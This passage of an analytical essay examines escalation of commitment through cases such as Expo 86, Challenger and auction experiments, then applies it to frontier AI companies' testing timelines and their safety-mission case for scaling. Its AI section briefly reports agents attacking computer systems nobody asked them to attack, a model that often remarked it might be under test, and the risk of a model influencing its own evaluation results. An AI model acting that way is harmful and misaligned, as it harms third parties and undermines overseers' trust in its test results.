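The Vancouver fair looked similar while it was under way. In 1978 the province expected to lose only $6 million on it, and the government stayed committed as the forecast loss grew. But the public liked the fair once it opened. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Expo 86* gives a final deficit of $311 million on spending of $802 million, and credits the fair with adding $3.7 billion to the Canadian economy. It also shows that the often-quoted total cost of $1.5 billion includes $698 million that participants spent themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Expo '86* reported almost no protest, largely because the organizers had planned for a deficit and would cover it with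 lottery money, although that money would otherwise have gone to public education.

British Columbia could therefore absorb its loss, which LILCO could not easily do. The province also got its fair, while Long Island paid for a plant that never supplied its customers. The fair may still have been a poor investment. The $3.7 billion is not profit, since some visitors would have spent their money elsewhere in Canada, and the Los Angeles Times found serious debate about how much the fair had helped the region. But in 1985 the two projects would have looked alike to anyone who judged them only by their rising estimates.

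Denver's automated baggage system held up the opening of its airport, so the city added a conventional system that let the airport open without relying on the automated one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*, which draws on more than 40 cases of troubled computing projects, uses the baggage system as its detailed example of de-escalation. Denver could back away from automated baggage handling and still have its airport, but LILCO could not close Shoreham without giving up nuclear power on Long Island.

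### What a case study can prove

Shoreham shows that a large company with engineers and accountants, overseen by regulators, can continue a project until it is a total loss. The case also shows the order of events, which a half-hour experiment cannot, and suggests causes that no one would have thought to include in a task for students, such as the rules on who pays for construction debt.

Case studies of escalation can't show how common it is or which cause mattered most, because researchers choose cases in which the organization kept going. Suppose that 100 companies see their costs double, 80 of them stop, and a researcher studies 15 of the other 20. All 15 may have powerful internal supporters and heavy debts. But the 80 that stopped may have had them too, in which case supporters and debts do not explain the difference. *Rethinking Project Escalation* (Berente, Salge and colleagues, 2022)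 compared 15 published cases of large information-system projects and found that decision-makers drew on different socially accepted reasons for continuing at different stages. That is a useful pattern to look for, but the comparison cannot show whether the justifications for cancelled projects had changed just as often.

Another weakness of the sequence Ross and Staw propose is that debts, contracts and departments also accumulate in successful projects, so structural causes will nearly always appear late, whether or not they keep a project going. Radzicki and colleagues also showed with a computer model that a history that looks like escalation can arise without any error of judgment. A better test would compare organizations that stopped with organizations that continued, where both had similar forecasts and debts.

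### What does reversing course cost a leader?

Experiments can isolate one of the social causes, which is that leaders risk their reputation by stopping. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) took up this idea in *Staying the Course* after executives in their classes defended their own escalation by arguing that abandoning a commitment does political harm that the textbook rule leaves out. The researchers recruited 3,888 people online for three experiments and analyzed about 2,620, excluding those who failed questions about the instructions.

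In the first experiment, participants read a story much like the one about the radar-blank plane. Some read that the chief executive finished the product anyway, and others that the executive stopped. On average, they rated the executive who finished higher for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in rated ability was smaller and could have been due to chance. They also rated the persistent executive as funnier, so part of the effect may be a general liking for people who persist.

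In the second experiment, each participant learned whether another person, actually fictitious, had chosen to continue or stop in the same story, and then decided how much of a small bonus to send that person. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the recipient could supposedly return some of it. Participants sent 60% of their bonus to people who had continued and 47% to people who had stopped. Dorison and colleagues report this as 29% more money, based on the unrounded figures.

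The observers' trust had some basis. In the third experiment, other participants made the choice themselves, and those who continued later returned 35% of the money, while those who stopped returned 31%. This difference suggests that a company that removes everyone who clings to a failing project may lose some of its more reliable people. It does not show that continuing makes people more honest, because participants chose whether to continue.

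The third experiment also tested whether people escalate to be seen doing so. Half of the participants knew that the other player would learn their choice, and the other half knew it would stay private. This made no detectable difference to whether they continued. The result is compatible with odds of continuing from about 16% lower to 32% higher when observed, so a modest effect is still possible. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so thoroughly that they follow them even in private. If so, letting someone make a difficult decision privately will not do much to reduce the pressure to continue.

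A leader who reverses course will therefore probably lose some people's trust, even if stopping is the better financial decision. A stronger financial case may not win them back, because they mainly doubt her integrity. How much this matters depends on who is watching. Lockheed's investors, who had money at stake, were delighted when the company ended its airliner program. The participants in these experiments were strangers playing once for small sums. The executive in the story had no chance to explain the decision and had not said beforehand what would justify stopping. If people value consistency between words and actions, a leader who had named such a condition might keep their trust by stopping when it was met, but the experiments did not test this.

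### How does an earlier mistake affect the next decision?

A manager's past mistakes may also affect her decisions. She may have kept a bad project too long, or dropped a good one and then watched a competitor succeed with it. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) reports two experiments comparing how these mistakes affect the next decision. The participants were managers responsible for new products, but the projects in the experiments were imaginary.

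The 126 managers in the first experiment advised on whether to launch a new airbag sensor. The company had spent €15.68 million on it and needed another €3 million. Forecast profit, sales and market share all fell short of the company's targets, and at the forecast profit of €250,000 a year the launch would take twelve years to earn back the €3 million. Before deciding, the managers read about their record on an earlier brake sensor. A randomly chosen group read that they had backed it and it had failed. The others read that they had advised against it and a competitor had succeeded with a similar one. Managers who read that they had missed an opportunity were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was small. The two past failures, the managers' appetite for risk and their knowledge of the industry together accounted for only about 5%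 of the variation in their answers.

In the second experiment, 176 managers made the earlier mistake themselves. They chose between continuing a project worth $1.16 million and selling it for $1.10 million, and either way they then learned that their choice had been wrong. Next they reconsidered an adhesive they had approved before. Its expected value had fallen to $1.17 million, and another company would pay $1.8 million for the technology. Continuing meant giving up about $630,000, yet 64% of the managers recommended it. Again, those who had quit too soon were more inclined to continue than those who had wrongly continued, by about 0.7 points.

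This experiment did not randomly assign managers to the mistakes they made, which would normally weaken the result. Here, the bias probably worked against the finding. Managers who like to continue would tend to continue the first project and end up in the group that had persisted too long, yet that group was less willing to continue the second time.

Nickel and colleagues explain the pattern by anticipated regret. Managers who expected to regret stopping were more likely to continue, and those who expected to regret continuing were less likely to. But the type of earlier mistake did not reliably change either kind of regret across the whole group, only among some managers. Those most drawn to gains and achievement expected more regret about stopping again if they had previously quit too soon, and those least concerned with avoiding losses expected more regret about continuing if they had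 previously persisted too long. Neither experiment included a group with no past failure, so it is unclear whether a missed opportunity makes people persist more, a failed launch makes them persist less, or both.

Managers who have experienced failure may only learn to avoid repeating their last error, rather than get better at stopping in general. A company whose best-known regret is a missed opportunity could therefore draw the wrong lesson from it. Groups may also make stopping harder. Nickel and colleagues summarize a simulation with 66 teams, by Huang and colleagues, in which shared hope increased escalation more than shared fear reduced it. They also summarize a study by Kier and colleagues in which entrepreneurs persisted longer with losing projects when their teams recommended it.

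### Which causes could an outsider observe in a frontier AI company?

Some structural and social causes leave records. Chip orders, data center leases and electricity contracts, where the company or its suppliers disclose them, show what the company has committed to pay. To know what stopping would cost, an outsider would also need the cancellation terms and the resale price of the capacity. Ownership records and shareholder agreements can show which investors have a vote and whether employees hold shares whose value depends on growth.

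Recruitment is partly visible as well. Job advertisements and founding documents show what goal a company offered its staff, and former employees sometimes explain publicly why they left. It is much less certain how the remaining staff would react to a halt, because people who joined for a safety mission might welcome one or might think it defeated the company's purpose. Public promises are the easiest to study because they have dates and exact wording. They can make a company look inconsistent for stopping, if it promised to build a certain system, or for continuing, if it promised to stop under the conditions it now faces.

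Outsiders mostly cannot observe the psychological causes. They may learn that a chief executive once held back a product and saw a rival succeed, but not whether she regrets it or whether the regret affects what she does next. Leaders' forecasts are usually private too, so it is difficult to tell a leader who expects continued scaling to go well from one who needs to believe it will. Even a fully documented possible cause may not have influenced the decision. A ten-year lease could be the reason a company trains its next model, or the company may have signed the lease because it already intended to train one.

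## What does time pressure do to the decision to continue?

LILCO had twenty years to reconsider its power plant. A company about to release an AI model may have a few weeks, and a bidder in an auction has seconds. Time pressure means having less time for a decision than one would otherwise take, and it could plausibly make continuing either more or less likely. Someone in a hurry may carry on with the existing plan because changing it takes thought, or may drop a troubled project because there is no time to repair it.

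People in a hurry think less thoroughly. In a 1974 experiment by Peter Wright, students judged cars from descriptions of their features. Those with little time relied on fewer features and gave more weight to the unfavorable ones. *Auctions and Auction Fever* (Ku, 2000) reviews later studies with similar results. Kruglanski and Freund found that time pressure made people rely more on the information they saw first and on the figure they started from. When Ordóñez and Benson asked people to price risky gambles, those short of time deliberated less and more often reused their strategy from earlier rounds.

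Of these habits, reusing the last strategy and clinging to the original forecast favor continuing a failing project, while giving extra weight to bad features favors stopping. Prospect theory explains some escalation by people's willingness to gamble when they face a loss. In the two experiments of *Tempus Fugit*, however, time pressure made people more cautious about gambles that could only lose money, and had no effect on gambles that could only win. When a gamble could end either way, people in a hurry became both more averse to losses and more attracted to gains, depending on how the experimenters described the gamble. The chance of breaking even seemed to matter. A hurried manager might therefore abandon a project that can only lose more, but continue one that might still recover everything.

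Searching for less information is also different from searching selectively. A 1987 study by Conlon and Parks suggested that people responsible for a failure look for different information from people who inherited it. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2012) repeated the study with a much better chance of detecting a difference, ran two improved versions, and found no difference. A leader with an hour to read the file will miss some bad news, but probably some good news too.

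At least one study, Horn's (2015) *Time pressure, personality, and information availability in escalation of commitment*, has directly tested whether time pressure affects escalation. Online participants completed an investment task with varying amounts of time and information, and Horn recorded how much money they put in. The availability of information made a significant difference, but time pressure did not. The result doesn't support the claim that haste by itself makes people escalate, though one online experiment can't rule out a modest effect, and a time limit on an imaginary investment may not feel much like a real deadline.

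### Threat and rivalry

Deadlines in business often come with a threat, such as a rival's product or running out of money. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organizations react in similar ways when their vital interests are threatened. They take in less information, through fewer channels, and a few people at the top take over the decisions. As a result, all three tend to fall back on the response they know best. The theory came from a review of other people's research, much of it on individuals under stress.

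Threat rigidity theory predicts that a company under threat will persist with its routines, which may or may not mean continuing a project. The theory predicts that a company used to responding to trouble by building a better product will do so again, while one used to closing divisions will close one. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of work on the theory in *Old Habits Die Hard* and found that researchers often cite it without keeping to its assumptions. They say research is still needed on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

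Rivalry combined with a deadline can lead people to exceed limits they have set for themselves. In the summer of 1999, Chicago displayed fiberglass cows in its streets and then auctioned them for charity. According to Ku, the auctioneers expected an average of $4,081 for each of the 65 cows in the live auction, but the cows sold for an average of $32,300. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan compared three explanations for why people bid more than they had planned: they were sensibly revising their valuations, they were escalating because of the time they had put in, or they were caught up in the heat of the moment. The data gave considerable support to the last explanation, some to escalation and little to the first. Bidders were most likely to exceed their limits near the end, when only a few rivals remained. The prices are weaker evidence, because the money went to charity and people had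 little idea what a fiberglass cow was worth.

Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan developed the competitive arousal model in 2005, in which rivalry, time pressure and an audience excite people and impair their judgment. Malhotra tested the model in *The desire to win* (2010) by varying the wording of the emails that told people they had been outbid. Wording that stressed competition increased bidding only when rivalry and time pressure were both present.

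The excitement may even come from an unrelated task. In an experiment reported in *Auction fever* (Adam, Ku and Lux, 2019), students matched symbols for ten minutes before making a single sealed bid on a jar of coins. Some had seven seconds for each answer, competed for prizes and listened to energizing music. Others had twice as long, easier puzzles, no competition and spa music. The first group bid about half a standard deviation more, although nobody hurried them when they bid. The experiment changed all these conditions together, so it can't show how much the time pressure contributed.

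Economists still dispute whether auction fever exists. *The Bidder's Curse* (Lee and Malmendier, 2007) found that 42% of auctions for a board game ended above the fixed price for the same game on the same webpage, but that only 17% of bidders overbid. Because the highest bidder wins, excessive prices do not show that most bidders were reckless. If 17% of people overbid and three unrelated people enter an auction, the chance that at least one is an overbidder is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%.

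Hafenbrädl and Woike's experiment in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* comes closest to combining rivalry, time pressure and sunk costs. Groups of four students bid for 10 Swiss francs while a countdown restarted after every bid. In seven groups, the two highest bidders both had to pay, but only the highest received the money. Six of these groups bid more than 10 francs, and the winners lost an average of 4.64 francs. In another seven groups, only the winner had to pay, and bids rarely passed 10 francs and never by more than half a franc. Those groups also had rivals and a countdown, so the difference came from making the second-highest bidder pay. The countdown's own effect is unknown because every group had one.

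Once someone is in such an auction, bidding again can be reasonable. Suppose a bidder has offered 9.75 francs and a rival has just bid 10. If she stops, she loses 9.75. Bidding 10.25 loses her only 0.25 if the rival gives up, but 10.25 if the rival bids again and she then stops. Bidding is better if the rival has more than a 5% chance of giving up. Each bid can therefore pass the forward-looking test while the sequence loses money, so the time to think is before the first bid. But asking people to set a nonbinding limit beforehand did not reduce their bidding. Business experience was not much protection either, since four of seven groups of executives also bid more than the prize was worth.

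### Fast decisions and the speed trap

This doesn't mean companies should decide slowly. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examines major decisions at eight microcomputer firms, based on interviews with every member of their top management. Four firms took six weeks to four months over decisions such as whether to change strategy or develop a new product, while the other four took six to eighteen months.

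The fast firms used more information than the slow ones. Their executives tracked bookings, cash and engineering milestones daily or weekly, so they had already reviewed much of the information they needed when a decision came up. One slow firm instead spent about six months forecasting technical trends. The fast teams also considered more options at once. A firm with the pseudonym Triumph weighed adopting a new strategy, adjusting the old one, selling its technology and liquidating the company. By contrast, a firm called Presidential spent nine months on a single product option, then needed five more months to find another when the first fell through.

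Eisenhardt argued that considering several options at once reduces escalation, because executives are less invested in any one option and can switch when they get bad news. This inference from the cases is plausible, but the study did not measure escalation. The study contradicts part of the threat-rigidity account, at least for speed, because firms with centralized power decided no faster than the rest.

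The fast firms did better afterwards, while one slow firm went bankrupt within about a year. Eisenhardt called the evidence on performance "tenuous", which is fair with only eight companies. Success alone probably doesn't explain the speed, because two of the fast firms were losing money when they made their decisions. Another slow firm replaced its chief executive, began deciding faster, and raised its sales by half. But deciding quickly is different from being short of time. Slow teams sometimes ended months of indecision with a snap choice that nobody had analyzed, and those choices look much more like decisions under time pressure than anything the fast teams did.

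A company can also create its own deadlines. In *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) followed an Internet start-up for 19 months and concluded that its need for fast action came partly from its earlier emphasis on speed. In a speed trap, quick decisions create commitments that leave less time before the next decision. Managers, who usually treat urgency as a fact about the market, then take the shorter time as proof that the company must decide quickly.

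A company can create a real deadline for itself by spending faster, even if no competitor has done anything. A start-up with $12 million that spends $1 million a month has a year before it needs new funds. If it hurries into an expansion that doubles its spending, it has six months. It then has less time to find out whether the expansion works, so it may rush into a second one to impress investors. If that doubles its spending again, it has three months.

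The start-up in the study posted college lecture notes online and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The trouble with silence at work*, destroyed itself. Leslie Perlow's later book on the dangers of silencing conflict came out of the same research, according to Harvard Gazette's *In business, silence is not golden* (2003). Avoiding an argument saves time but leaves the disagreement unresolved. Eisenhardt's fast teams, by contrast, had plenty of conflict and were good at resolving it. One start-up that failed during the dotcom crash can't show how common the trap is, and Eisenhardt didn't follow her firms long enough to know whether any fell into it later.

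### Challenger and the burden of proof

Time pressure can also change what a person must prove to stop. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stop the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints from sealing. They wanted to wait until the rings were at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, their temperature on the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers on the conference call attacked their reasoning, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven crew members.

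Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. Normally, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly.

The evidence that night could not have met either standard. The engineers discussed flights with damaged O-rings, one of which had launched at 75 degrees. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63 degrees or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66 or above. That pattern is alarming, but no earlier damage had destroyed a shuttle, and no shuttle had launched in cold like that expected for this flight. When the evidence is this thin, the decision depends on the starting assumption. Suppose the evidence was compatible with any chance of disaster between one in a thousand and one in five. A rule that requires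 proof of a risk below one in a thousand would postpone the launch, and a rule that requires proof of a risk above one in five would let it go ahead.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled to keep to their schedule. Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had examined damaged O-rings, judged the risk acceptable and flown again, a process she called the normalization of deviance. NASA always required numbers in its reviews, and on the call the night before the launch, the engineers had to contradict their own earlier reports with an argument that rested partly on judgment. In her account, each successful flight had shifted more of the burden of proof onto anyone arguing against a launch, and the managers on the call thought they were applying their usual standards.

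Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan attributed too much to culture and too little to power. The engineers had recognized the danger and said so, but their managers overruled them after one executive told another to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The commission had likewise concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position to accommodate a major customer. NASA was also under schedule pressure. It had planned 15 flights for 1986 after flying nine in 1985.

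But NASA had postponed this launch several times in the preceding days, for reasons including weather and a faulty hatch. Managers evidently accepted delay when they thought a problem warranted it, so they were not determined to launch no matter what. This supports Vaughan's account of how they saw the O-rings. Perrow's objection applies more strongly to Thiokol, where the people who overruled the engineers had a contract to consider.

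### How much time do frontier AI companies allow for testing?

OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before its release in March 2023. It gave its later models less time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week that May to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

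In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for checks that had once taken months. Some testers of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

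Some outside groups had longer. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do unaided, got access to o3 about three weeks before its release. It said it had worked in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have improved the model's performance. For GPT-5, released that August, METR had about four weeks. The reported times therefore have not declined steadily, and they differ between testers of the same model.

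In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the evaluation software and fix problems. It acknowledged that a model with bad aims could exploit this to influence its own results. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, received an early version on January 24, twelve days before release. Apollo saw no blatant misconduct, but because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test, Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

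AI companies sometimes release a model before publishing its safety test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its first model card about three weeks later. Google called the March release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card six weeks later. Both companies may have finished testing before release, but people were using the models before outsiders could check the results.

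The time between releases is easier to establish:

| Company | Earlier release | Next release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 12, 2025 | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | 29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, August 5, 2025 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, August 5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | 111 |
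| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 238 |

These intervals don't measure how long companies spend on testing, since a company can test one model while training the next, and a small update may need less work than a new generation. Rivalry seems to affect the pace of releases. At the start of December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and GPT-5.2 came out ten days later. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date. She may well be right, since companies plan models months ahead. We can't infer from the auction experiments whether excitement affected anyone's judgment at OpenAI, and a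 company may have sound competitive reasons to hurry.

Eisenhardt's firms lend some support to OpenAI's point about automation, since they decided quickly because they measured things all the time. A developer with thousands of tests ready to run can learn more in a week than it once could in a month. But ready-made tests cover dangers someone has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that people need time to find new capabilities.

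How shorter testing affects the decision to release a model depends on the burden of proof. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and testers have a 10% chance of finding it on any given day. If the company releases a model unless testers find a danger, cutting the tests from thirty days to five raises the chance of missing this capability from 4% to 59%. If the company must first show that the model is safe, unfinished tests are a reason to wait or to add protection.

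Companies have sometimes added safeguards before establishing that a model was dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model could substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established this. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Both companies released their models with the added protection instead of holding them back until tests could settle the question.

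## How does a safety mission come to justify continued scaling?

Anthropic and OpenAI released those models while warning that later ones could be catastrophic. They defend building them largely by what they think would happen if they stopped, which is that other people would build the same technology with less care. In its strongest form, the argument has six steps:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not a careful company takes part.
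2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on how its developers build it.
3. A careful company can make its own models safer and induce other companies to improve theirs.
4. It can do much more of both at the frontier than with small or outdated models.
5. Staying at the frontier takes ever more capable models, and revenue to pay for them.
6. A careful company should therefore keep scaling.

Most of these steps appear in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic bases the first step on scaling laws, which several of its founders worked out in 2019 and which show that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. It justifies the fourth on the grounds that the worst problems may arise only in systems near human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic also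 expects that if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models can prove it. So even a company that thought it might eventually call for a halt would have a reason to build them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the second step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that developers can change the odds of disaster by how they train, test and restrain their models, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

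OpenAI adopted a version of the fourth step in its 2018 Charter, where it said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affected society, since policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It took the fifth step a year later, when it set up a for-profit arm and explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Google DeepMind puts less weight on rivals. Its founders started the company in 2010, when it had no comparable competitor, and its stated aim of building AI responsibly to benefit humanity would be a reason to build it even if nobody else were trying. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would like the final stages of development to take place in an international project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

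The sixth step doesn't follow from the other five. A careful company at the frontier also gives its rivals a target to match, trains people they can hire, and shows investors that the technology is profitable. If this brings powerful AI sooner, there will be less time to make it safe. The argument also needs the premise that the company's contribution to safety outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race.

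### A small model of the argument

Let R be the chance of an AI catastrophe if the company did not exist. Let s be the number of percentage points by which its safety work lowers that chance, and a the number by which its acceleration of the race raises it. Then

risk with the company = R − s + a.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose R is 10%. If s is 2 and a is 1, the risk falls to 9% and the company makes the world safer. If s is 1 and a is 2, the risk rises to 11%. The first five steps could all be true in either case.

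Amodei accepts that both quantities exist. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic's purpose is to make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. In the model's terms, he thinks s has been larger than a. Most of his critics think s was never larger, or that it no longer is.

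Even if s is larger, the model only shows that the company should exist, not how fast it should go. Suppose a company that stays slightly behind the leader keeps most of its influence but adds much less to the race, so that s is 1.6 and a is 0.4. The risk is then 8.8%, lower than the 9% it achieves as the leader. Amodei says his strategy works less powerfully for a company that is not in the lead, but still works to some extent. The important quantity is therefore how much less powerful it is, and a company that compares itself only with a world in which it never existed will not look for it.

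The model also leaves out the benefits of AI. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and someone who shares that hope may accept a higher risk to get there sooner. That can be a reasonable position, but it is different from arguing that scaling serves safety, because it accepts that scaling may raise the risk.

### Where self-justification could enter

Nobody can measure s or a, so a company has to estimate them, and small errors matter. If s is 1 and a is 2, an executive who overestimates s by a little more than one point will think the company is reducing the risk when it is increasing it.

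Suppose the company's researchers discover that a safety method they relied on fails on larger models. This would normally be a reason to lower s. But an executive could reply that the problem is evidently harder than anyone knew, so the world needs careful people at the frontier even more. If she had put s at 1 and a at 2, and the failure leads her to raise s to 2.5, her estimate changes from the company adding one point of risk to the company removing half a point.

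She may be right, because finding out that a method fails contributes to safety if rivals would have missed it. One way to check her reasoning is to ask what she would have said if the method had worked. An honest estimate of s before the test must equal the average of her possible estimates afterwards, weighted by the probability of each result. If success and failure were equally likely, and success would have raised s from 1 to 1.5, failure must lower it to 0.5. An executive who would raise s after either result is not using the test to learn.

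Bad news can also raise the assumed danger of rivals. Suppose the company's safety work removes a tenth of the risk that would exist without it (R), and its acceleration adds a fifth. If R is 10%, the safety benefit s is 1 percentage point and the acceleration harm a is 2, so the company increases risk overall. If an alarming experiment then convinces everyone that R is really 25%, s rises to 2.5 and a rises to 5, which makes the risk with the company 27.5%. An executive who compares the new s with the old a would wrongly conclude that the company now reduces risk. News that AI in general is more dangerous raises both s and a without changing which is larger. Only news that rivals are more dangerous than the company itself would change that.

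In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and that similar but less severe ones had occurred at Anthropic. He concluded that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he does not want them to stop training. Two of the three parts of his plan depend on other companies or governments agreeing. Still, he responded to bad news by moving toward caution, whereas self-justification predicts that he would have used it to argue that the world needed Anthropic in front.

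### Is there a race to the top?

Much of s has to come from what other companies do, because one company's careful models would not prevent a disaster caused by another company's. Amodei calls a company's influence on its competitors the "race to the top". Competitors adopt published safety methods, imitate practices that attract good staff, and face better-informed public scrutiny. He adds that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

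He says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he reports, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Competition over staff could plausibly improve safety this way. But he has a stake in this account, and he sees what his recruits do but not what else his rivals were considering.

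The spread of safety frameworks fits the claim. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But Anthropic's example was only one of several pressures, since the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and outside researchers were promoting the same idea. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is better evidence, because it is a long and mostly hostile essay, and critics seldom concede points to an opponent without some reason. It grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and it credits commercial success with giving the company influence over policy.

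Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and started the AI boom anyway. This is consistent with the first step of the argument, that one company's restraint does not hold back the field. The episode also shows that Anthropic was once willing to give up being first.

The history before 2021 is less favorable. Anthropic says that several of its founders led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei argued there that OpenAI should scale its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have time to make them safe. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually. The team planned to use ten thousand specialized chips, when a model that used a few dozen was considered large. Hao reports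 that GPT-3 then persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and that Google's leaders did not commit to them until ChatGPT frightened them. Critics in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources and supplied many of Anthropic's early staff, have concluded that these researchers sped up the race they later cited as their reason for taking part.

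Hao's evidence is about when companies began to scale, so it can't show that they would never have done so otherwise. Google had invented the underlying technology, and a researcher who moved to DeepMind in 2019 was already arguing for larger language models. Amodei also argues that a pause would have made little sense even in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, safety researchers lost little when companies used up those early years by scaling.

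That defense of the founders' early work counts against scaling at full speed today. Amodei now calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how AI can go wrong, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If time has become that valuable, speeding up the race by a month does more harm now than it did in 2020, which is presumably one reason Amodei asks for a slower pace. Like a sunk cost, the effect of the GPT-3 work can't be undone, and it matters to the next decision only as evidence of how strongly rivals respond when someone pulls ahead.

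Anthropic's stated strategy has changed. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes three stages. The company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing forward as desirable. The 2023 document supports the middle stage, as Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. A critique summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum in *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* accuses the leadership of letting early investors and staff believe that Anthropic would release only second-best models, and of never clearly acknowledging the change once it released models such as Claude 3 Opus.

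A company can legitimately change its views as it learns. In a public reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said experience had repeatedly taught him that the race to the top works far better from the frontier. He may be right, but in each of Zarkesh's stages the company found reasons to scale more than in the stage before, and a company that is learning honestly should usually find some reasons to scale less. The September 2026 call for slower progress may be one example, if Anthropic's own pace changes.

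### What would count against the argument?

Each empirical step implies that some observations would weaken it:

| Step | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Someone will build it anyway | Rivals slow down when the company does, and speed up when it releases a stronger model |
| The company makes others safer | Rivals drop the practices they copied once these cost them sales, or had planned them already |
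| Safety work needs frontier models | Methods developed on older models work equally well on new ones |
| Revenue serves the mission | The company regularly chooses growth when growth and safety conflict |

None of these is easy to observe, but outsiders could study them all. The third may be the easiest to study, because researchers can test whether a method developed on one generation of models works on the next.

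Anthropic came closest to naming such evidence in 2023. It described a "pessimistic scenario" in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe and developers must therefore not build it. Anthropic said its role would then be to gather proof and sound the alarm. The main indicator would be the failure of its own safety techniques. It wrote that it should assume it might be in that scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, because the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

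This rule is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on whoever says that continuing is safe. NASA's normal procedure did the same, but the Challenger engineers' managers did not. However, Anthropic did not say what evidence would be sufficient, how many techniques would have to fail, or which models counted as very advanced. A company could therefore stop early or never stop, and claim in either case to have followed the rule. In his notes on the document, the researcher Andy Matuschak also objected that Anthropic had not discussed incentives. Its founders, funders and staff would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and he thought a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. Anthropic did say that its belief in rapid progress might reflect a bias from working on AI, but this concerns how fast AI will improve, not whether Anthropic should be the one improving it.

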